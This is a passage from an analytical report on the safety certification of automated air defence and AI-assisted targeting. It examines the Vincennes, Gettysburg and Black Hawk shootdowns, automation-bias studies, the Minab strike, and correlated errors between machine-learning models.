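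| What the operator needs | Evidence a certifier could ask for |
|---|---|
| Time | Decision times measured in exercises, with the workload of combat |
| Independent information | A source that could still be right when the software is wrong |
| Training | Results from trials in which the software errs without warning |
| Authority to refuse | Records of refusals and of what happened to the people who refused |

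The operator's time to decide begins when they learn that there is a decision to make and ends when a refusal can no longer prevent the harm. A rule that permits refusal does not give operators enough authority on its own. If they have to justify every refusal but never an approval, they will probably learn to approve.

An operator needs all four. Even a well-trained operator with ten minutes to decide cannot check whether a label is wrong without independent information.

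### The USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's air defence system of radar, computers and missiles, but the crew identified the aircraft and decided to fire. Because Aegis recorded its data on tape, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) could compare what the system had shown with what the crew reported.

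The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military, at 10.17 a.m., 27 minutes late, bound for Dubai. The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats. When one of its two main guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
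|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Civilian only | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending, and at 7,800 feet in the ship's report afterwards |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots in the same report |
| Path | Steady, inside the air corridor | Moving into an attack position |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner's track as it took off, but the device that displayed IFF replies did not follow the track unless he moved its range setting by hand. The range stayed set near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship and appeared to come from the airliner.

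The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer who was sure the aircraft was an F-14 and ended up shouting his warnings. Three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit new data to what they already expect. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the distance, which was falling, and others might have mistaken it for the height.

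Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Much of his attention was on the gunboats, and General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer, probably because the airline pilots were too busy during the climb to monitor the distress frequency. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that distance. An officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

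The captain of another American ship, the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had judged the same aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a civilian flight and said they told an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing this. The published timeline shows no message passing either judgement to Rogers.

Experience in the Gulf had also prepared the crew for military aircraft rather than airliners. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. Yet in a single week that summer, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre. The *Vincennes* had also missed two regional exercises because the Navy sent it to the Gulf early, and the officer coordinating the ship's air defence had not finished qualifying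 for that post.

### Whether Aegis worked as designed

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time reported the leaked findings under the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The conclusion is sound as a verification finding, because the radar tracked the airliner accurately, but the system's design made the crew's errors easier to make.

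The large screens in front of Rogers and his advisers could not show altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive readings on a small console display. Rogers normally left that to others. His air defence adviser had the readings in front of him but did not check them, because he trusted the people making the reports.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Aegis in his endorsement of the inquiry, noting that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. But he also wanted the vital data shown on the large screens, perhaps with the word "ascending" or "descending" beside a track. Fogarty recommended displaying altitude there and making the IFF device follow the selected track. These changes would fix problems in the design, so it is hard to argue that the design played no part because the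 system worked "as designed".

The reviewers also disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and he censured the adviser who passed it on. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, given everything else Rogers believed, and the Defense Secretary withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation.

The timeline contains another possible cause. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474, which later changed to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator who called up 4474 got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Anyone still using the old number would have read that aircraft's figures, which might explain the 445 knots in the ship's report. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships, and there is no proof that anyone made this mistake. Still,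 engineers could have identified the hazard of reusing a number within minutes before the system was in use.

Gene Rochlin, a Berkeley scholar of large technical systems, argued in *Trapped in the Net* (1997) that blaming operators for such accidents diverts attention from the systems they have to work in. The Navy had already begun to address part of this problem in 1990 with a research program on tactical decisions under stress, which developed new displays and training for ships' crews.

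The crew's errors persisted in the first public account of the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially described the airliner as diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. A certifier who relied on operators' accounts of the incident, without recorded data, would have drawn the wrong lessons.

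### Hawley's argument about supervision

The *Vincennes* crew ignored correct data from a machine, while the Patriot crews of 2003 accepted wrong data from one. Hawley believes people accept wrong data because of the job that automation leaves them.

When a computer takes over the routine work, the operator has to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. People are bad at watching for long periods when nothing happens. Major General Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's assessment, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who seldom control the system also lose skill and take longer to understand a situation when they have to take over. They then face unusual situations that the software could not handle and that simulators are least able to reproduce.

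Some evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

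Hawley concludes that automation often calls for more training, because operators must understand how the software reaches its decisions as well as how to fight. After 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. He argues that an undertrained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one. In MIL-STD-882E's terms, the software moves from category 2 to category 1 without any change to its code.

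For about 20 years, air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. Hawley found that officials would claim to meet the requirement with little more than a person sitting at the console. The current policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not much easier to measure.

The Army improved Patriot after 2003. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes one change, a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, the system cannot fire until an operator consents to the engagement. Weapon Safe replaced the wartime practice of keeping launchers on standby.

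Training changed less. Hawley's team showed Patriot crews a method based on repeated practice with difficult cases under expert instructors. After the successful demonstration, units could acquire more training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs, although research suggests that people need several years of full-time practice to become competent at such complex work. A program that counts on expert operators therefore also relies on the personnel system, and training already ranks last among safety measures.

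Much of this argument rests on Hawley's experience with a single weapon, though it fits the wider research on automation. It also gives certifiers no threshold for operator training. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises such a system, and he doubts that anyone can do the job reliably.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

If supervision depends on the organization as well as the machine, two services with similar machines should get different results. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which offer much the same settings, from fully manual identification to automatic engagement. Army guidance in 2002 made the automatic setting Patriot's default. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand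 even in an automatic mode. The Navy also teaches them that the equipment can fail.

Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's practice as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. They conclude that neither approach removes the risk, since the Navy's did not prevent the *Vincennes* shootdown. They also write that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian, which goes further than the official inquiry. Aegis recorded a civilian IFF code, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used those codes, and the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves.

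The comparison is useful but loose. A cruiser has a much larger crew than a Patriot battery and faces different threats. Some of the evidence for the Navy's approach comes from a 1991 training manual, written three years after the shootdown. In it, the Navy tells sailors to have more units check a contact that gives no IFF reply, but to assume it is an enemy if time is short. A crew that followed this advice could have fired at the Tornado, whose transponder was dead, as the Patriot crew did.

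In December 2024, another Aegis ship made a mistake like the one in 1988. The cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, but both crew members ejected and survived.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Investigators can't tell from accidents how common it is, because they mostly see the cases that ended badly, but experimenters can measure it by deliberately making the system give wrong output.

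Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simple flight simulator in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some students had a computer aid that usually told them when a gauge needed attention, and others had only the gauges. When the aid did not report an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid wrongly told students to act, about 65% obeyed, although the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

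Professional training does not remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
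| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, which supports Hawley's case for expertise. But even the experts were wrong more than half the time. If operators did as well as these experts against a classifier that labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile, they would reduce wrong engagements only to about one in 1,800. Few engineers would accept an interlock that failed so often. (The figures are only a rough guide to air defence, because a radiologist chooses among several categories and some of the scans may have been hard to classify without any suggestion.)

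Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group got correct advice throughout, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%.

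A little knowledge of AI may increase automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military identification task. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) comes closest to testing a decision to fire. Participants saw images briefly, then decided from memory whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in most cases and became much less accurate, even though the robot had no useful information. The participants were not soldiers and no lives were at stake, so a real crew might behave differently.

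### The case for less human control

People also make fatal identification errors when they aren't relying on a computer. Fogarty called visual identification the only positive way to tell a commercial or friendly aircraft from a hostile one. Six years later, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

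Automation can prevent such mistakes. Fatigue and the expectation of an attack on a holiday weekend do not affect an interlock that checks for a friendly IFF reply. On the *Vincennes*, a check of the recorded altitude would have contradicted the report of a dive. That would have removed one of the reasons to fire, although it would not have proved the aircraft harmless, since a fighter can attack while climbing.

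Hawley himself supports near-autonomous operation against a large ballistic missile attack, because people cannot keep up. Operators who trust the system too little can interfere with a defence that would otherwise work, and the missiles that get through may kill the people the system is protecting.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments and supports using operators more selectively. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

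A safeguard has to work in the rare cases where the software is wrong, and average performance is an imperfect measure of that. Still, these results are a reason to give the operator a different job from the software's. Looking again at the radar's own label adds very little, but an operator who phones headquarters to ask about returning flights adds information that the radar lacks.

### Software that recommends targets

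Armed forces now use AI to decide which places to attack as well as to identify what is approaching. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Staff can plan strikes by clicking and dragging in one program, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that work that once took hours or days now takes minutes. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

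Software like Maven does not fire weapons, so a military program can easily describe it as advisory. There appears to be no public record of Maven's control category, but a certifier can apply the same test to the people who review its recommendations.

The time available for human review is the easiest part of this safeguard to check. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one after another in a day would have 86 seconds per target, and twenty teams splitting the work would have about 29 minutes per target. The actual review time could be much longer, because planners may have examined many of the targets long before the war, but then the certifier should ask when someone last checked them.

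Reviewers' independence is harder to judge. Several reviewers may approve a target because they all read the same outdated database entry, much as two Patriot batteries seemed to confirm each other's false track. In that case, three approvals provide little more assurance than one.

Accuracy figures for one part of the software help only a little. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites older results in which Maven recognized objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%. Current versions may do much better, but correctly recognizing a building in a photograph does not establish what people now use it for.

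### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other reports put the dead at 170 or more. News organizations have cited American officials confirming that the United States was involved. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

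Most of the reported causes concern outdated information. An analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that planners missed the analyst's note and that the relevant intelligence systems did not share data. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target.

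AI's role is much less clear. The military used Maven in the opening attack, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. O'Connor also mentions reports that blamed overreliance on AI. None of this establishes whether AI recommended the school, whether people had already put it on a list, or what the reviewers saw before approving the strike.

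The debate has therefore been mostly about the process. An analysis in Lawfare attributes the problem to the Pentagon's practices rather than the mere presence of AI. It cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021, in which people misidentified the target and killed 10 civilians. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have too little time to review targets and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software assembles so much of the intelligence. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that mistaken strikes often begin with assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing tasks.

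Both views fit what is known about Minab. If people entered the wrong information, the error did not start with AI, but faster planning could still have left less opportunity to find it. The Pentagon has not published the review times and records needed to tell whether it did.

Supporters of AI targeting argue that better software could reduce such errors, but there is little evidence for this so far. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of the technology in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose over the period, but that does not show that the technology caused the increase.

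Lewis told O'Connor that militaries seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not build them. Program managers can use the 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E to require such features. By September 2026, US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and begun using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A tool that compared new satellite images with old ones could have flagged the walls and the entrance at Minab, but one that only checked whether a target matched its database entry would have approved the school again.

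## Connecting systems that were approved separately

A fighter's transponder, a ship's radar and the data link between them usually go through separate approvals, under separate program offices. Even if each meets its own requirements, the combined system can still misidentify an aircraft.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fighter's transponder answers every valid IFF query, and the ship's receiver passes each reply to the combat computer within two seconds, as required. The computer attaches a reply to a radar track only if their positions are within 300 metres of each other, so that one aircraft's reply isn't attached to another's track. But a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 500 metres in two seconds. If the reply takes that long, the computer discards it and the jet stays on the screen as "unknown". All three devices would pass their own tests. A joint trial with helicopters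 flying at 100 metres per second would not reveal the problem either, because a helicopter would move at most 200 metres before its reply arrived.

Engineers call a group of separately managed systems that work together a *system of systems*. A group of *n* systems has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five systems have 10 and 20 systems have 190. Each system's certificate rests on assumptions about what the others will send it, so certifying every system separately doesn't show that the pairs are safe.

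### Who analyses the combination

The most basic check is *interface analysis*. For each connection, engineers write down what one system sends, in which units and how often, and what the receiving system does if a message is missing, late, wrong or out of date. In the example, an engineer who asked what happens to a late IFF reply would find the fault on paper.

MIL-STD-882E also has a broader task, Task 209, for systems of systems. Analysts look for hazards that would not exist in any of the systems alone and write requirements to remove or reduce them. Like the standard's other detailed analyses, the task is mandatory only if the contract names it. A contractor assigned it needs design details of equipment that other companies built for other offices, and has no power to change the equipment.

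Joint trials can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, if they use the real equipment and crews. But each trial covers only one combination of ships, aircraft and software versions, and that combination changes with the next deployment. Trials also occupy ships and consume fuel, which makes them easy to cut.

No single program office is responsible for the combined system. Each program manager has a budget, a hazard record and a chain of risk acceptance for one system. The combination exists only once a commander assembles ships and aircraft for an operation, and that commander normally controls neither the software nor the hazard records. The Pentagon has a large effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons, but GAO's 2025 report *Defense Command and Control* still recommended a framework to guide the effort's investments and measure its progress, and a way for the services to share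 lessons. The review covered management, not safety, but if the effort had no common framework for its spending, it seems unlikely to have had one for its hazards.

### The *Gettysburg*, 22 December 2024

The cruiser *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group in the Red Sea. That night the cruiser's crew mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18s for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel movement, and fired at them. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025.

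The cruiser *Gettysburg* and the carrier *Truman* had practised little together. A group exercise before the deployment shrank from ten days to two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The *Gettysburg* operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined on 18 December. Its officers took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched three days later, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

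The ship had several ways to identify an aircraft, and all of them had problems that night or in the weeks before it:

| Source | What it normally provides | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | An encrypted reply from the aircraft's transponder | Failed on and off; old replies stayed on the display and encrypted ones did not appear |
| Link 16 data link | The aircraft's own broadcast of its position and identity | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
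| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | Radar data from several ships and aircraft, combined into shared tracks | IFF replies did not match up with the shared tracks |
| The cruiser's SPY-1 radar | Position, height and speed | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed on the ship |
| E-2D radar aircraft | A view of the area from above | Radar fault |

According to the timeline in Air Force Times, the Americans launched the strikes at about 5 p.m. GMT on 21 December. Link 16 failed an hour later and came back just after 9 p.m. The Houthis retaliated with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, and the carrier's commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the group. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to object.

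As the jets returned, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system had malfunctioned and thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Because of the helicopter landing, the radar's coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the engagements. Operators tagged the two returning F/A-18s as "unknown", and the team then concluded they were anti-ship missiles.

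The cruiser fired its first missile at 11.25 p.m. GMT on 21 December, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the nearer jet saw it rise and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Within about a minute the cruiser fired again, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser's crew also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it. The strike group's battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, did not order it to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

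Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes investigators as concluding that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged the decision against all the information available to him, not only what he had noticed. They also found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Navy has not disclosed what action it took against anyone.

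### Training faults and software faults

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The summary mentions no fault in the IFF, the data link or any other equipment.

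In their conclusion about the captain, the investigators cited the deficient IFF, track sharing and Link 16 identity messages as well as the crew's weak proficiency. A Navy officer then told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" but extended across the surface fleet. Another said more than $55 million had been spent on Aegis fixes since the shootdown. The Aviationist lists malfunctions in the IFF system and the E-2D's radar but also writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which may be true if "mechanical" means broken hardware.

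The emphasis on training has some basis. Someone who knew the flight plan could have asked why two "missiles" were following the carrier's landing route. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, which is the automation bias described earlier. But the new watch didn't know that the IFF was unreliable, and the crew had not properly reported the system failures up the chain of command. It is much easier to tell operators which display is broken than to train them to doubt every display. The software fault was also fleet-wide, so a better-trained crew on another ship could have faced the same missing replies.

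Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more technical account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its report. He writes that three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the same Aegis program: encrypted IFF replies, the Link 16 messages in which aircraft identify themselves, and reports from operators who recognize aircraft by their radar emissions. If he is right, this was a common-cause failure, because one faulty program could hold up all three at once.

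Eyer adds that the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid encrypted reply. This interlock is sound, but it relied on the same IFF replies that were getting stuck. He also says that at least one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet earlier, another had recognized its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, and someone on the carrier had announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly. Several people in the group had therefore identified the jet correctly, but none of them got that information to the captain in time.

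His sources are unnamed, so his details deserve some caution, although they fit the official findings on IFF and Link 16. The public findings do not confirm his most serious claim, that the Navy's engineers delivered the program with significant known faults and didn't tell the ship. He accepts that all such software arrives with some known faults and that most are trivial. Accepting faults one at a time is a problem because a delay in IFF replies or a Link 16 outage may be tolerable only while the other system works. An official who accepts either fault needs to know about the other.

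The fixes may not have solved every problem. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* covers tests in fiscal year 2025, including one on another cruiser. It reports continuing concerns about the stability of the software in the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar, but does not link these problems to the shootdown.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. This unusually direct admission describes the gap in ownership well. To assess the total, he would have needed the known software faults from each program office, the ship's own defect reports and a judgement of how they combined. The defect reports were incomplete, and there is no public sign that anyone had gathered the software faults or judged how they combined with the ship's defects.

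### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

In an earlier case, American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, although no weapon was faulty. The helicopters' unencrypted IFF was transmitting the code for flights outside the no-fly zone. The helicopter crews had not received the separate code used inside the zone, so the F-15s' queries on that code got no answer. The F-15s' encrypted query also got no lasting reply, and investigators never established why. The helicopters and fighters were on different radio frequencies, and the crew of the Air Force radar plane responsible for controlling both did not warn the F-15 pilots that friendly helicopters were in the area.

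The pilots then flew past for a visual check and still misidentified the helicopters. Each service had procedures that made sense for its own flights. An interface analysis could have revealed the mismatch in codes just by establishing which code a helicopter transmits after it crosses into the zone, but the Army and the Air Force would have had to do that analysis together.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

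Allied forces add another boundary, because an American program office can't order changes to Kuwaiti equipment or procedures. On 2 March 2026 Kuwait time, in the first days of the war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many people took this to mean ground-launched missiles.

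Within two days, The Wall Street Journal reported a different version, which The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) summarizes. Citing people familiar with the initial reports, the newspaper said the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the American jets. The two versions may not contradict each other, since fighters are part of a country's air defences. Unverified videos support the Journal's version. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes footage that appears to show a Kuwaiti fighter close to a burning F-15E. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site he could imagine one accidental launch but not three.

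In June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis. Iranian state television has an obvious interest in the story. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported the claim but still described the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated.

No final findings appear to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which includes events from September, gives the cause only as friendly fire. On 6 December, the Associated Press still attributed the shootdowns to Kuwaiti air defences in Toropin (2026), *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, so wrong codes or a broken transponder could have played a part, but The Aviationist points out that a missing reply alone isn't normally enough to justify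 firing. Until the investigators publish, we cannot tell whether equipment, procedures or the pilot failed, so the case is weak evidence about connected systems.

Toropin's article reported that an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The Pentagon has said it will now use that phrase instead of "friendly fire". The new term describes the last step, aiming at the wrong aircraft, so it fits poorly with cases like the *Gettysburg*, where much had gone wrong before anyone chose a target.

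### How a learned component's errors spread

A track sent from one ship to another usually carries a label, such as "missile", and much less evidence than the sender had. If a neural network on the first ship labels a jet as a missile, crews on other ships see a missile symbol. The second ship's software may use that label in its own classification and send the result back, so the first crew seems to have confirmation from another ship. Conventional software can produce the same false confirmation, but engineers on the receiving side can read its classification criteria and compare them with their own. With a neural network, they can specify the format and timing of the label, but not the situations in which it will be wrong.

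Two separate networks can also make the same mistake without exchanging anything. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines the *error correlation* of two models as the statistical correlation between their errors on the same inputs. It is 0 if one model's errors carry no information about the other's, and 1 if they always err together. If each model is wrong with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

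*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Suppose that 10,000 friendly aircraft and one real missile pass two ships. Each ship's network always recognizes the missile but mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100. A single network then puts 100 false missiles and one real one on the screen, so a missile label is right about 1% of the time. The table shows how much it helps if both ships report a missile:

| Second ship's label | Friendly aircraft that both label as missiles | Chance that a doubly reported missile is real |
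|---|---|---|
| Independent (*ρ* = 0) | 1 | 50% |
| Slightly correlated (*ρ* = 0.1) | 11 | 8% |
| Strongly correlated (*ρ* = 0.5) | 51 | 2% |
| Copied from the first ship (*ρ* = 1) | 100 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of a second opinion. A crew can't see the correlation on the screen, because two matching labels look the same whatever the correlation is.

### Measured correlations between models

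The available measurements come from language models answering questions, not from networks that recognize targets, and they show that errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. On average, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests, where random choice would give about 13%, and 60% of the time on another. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so using better models may not make the errors more independent.

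That measure matters less for a network that has only two labels to choose from, since any two wrong answers are then the same. How often the models are wrong together matters more there. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and all 15 failed together on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the rest, they would have all failed together on only one question in 33,000. A majority vote of the 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

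Averaging numerical estimates can fail for the same reason. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. If the biases of 15 models were independent, averaging their answers should reduce the typical bias by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. Averaging did not reduce the bias at all on one of the four data sets, and the largest reduction on any of them was by a factor of 1.65. Errors in the answer key explained little of the shortfall.

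Buying the two networks from different suppliers may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same basic design, while the study of estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Pairs can also vary widely. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a measure of how often two models give the same wrong answer to hard science questions was 0.465 for one pair and 0.021 for another. A program office therefore can't reliably tell from the suppliers' names whether two networks will fail independently, but it can run both on the same inputs and count the joint errors.

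These figures don't transfer directly to air defence. Language models learn from much the same public text, whereas two target classifiers might use different sensors and separate data. Yet armed forces have few recordings of enemy missiles, so two contractors could easily train on the same ones. A radar classifier and an infrared classifier would probably share fewer errors than two radar classifiers would, because a false radar track gives off no heat. Both could still fail on a friendly aircraft missing from both data sets.

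The rule of three still applies to the pair, so testers need as many joint trials without a shared error as they would need error-free trials of a single network with the same error rate. As with the separately written programs described earlier, they can't multiply the two error rates unless someone has shown that the errors are independent.

A less demanding protection would be for each shared track to carry a record of the sensor and software version that produced its label. The receiving computer could then detect when its own label had come back and not count it as confirmation. Engineers from every program that uses the link would have to agree on that record, and a system that left it out could still pass its own certification.

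## Making the safety case and accepting the remaining risk

A weapons program produces many documents before its weapon is ready for fielding. *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts* (Schumeg, 2022) lists 15 kinds that a US Army program may need for safety alone, none of them specific to AI. They range from an electromagnetic radiation certificate to a signed acceptance of mishap risk.

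Engineers have to turn the evidence into an argument that the weapon as a whole is safe enough to use, because certificates alone don't show this. People outside the program have to question that argument, and a named official has to accept the risk that remains.

### A short model safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a stated use and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Suppose an army wants to field an air defence unit whose learned classifier advises an operator. The top claim might be that, when the unit guards a fixed site, it will fire at fewer than one in a million of the friendly aircraft that pass. With invented figures, the case could look like this:

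| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
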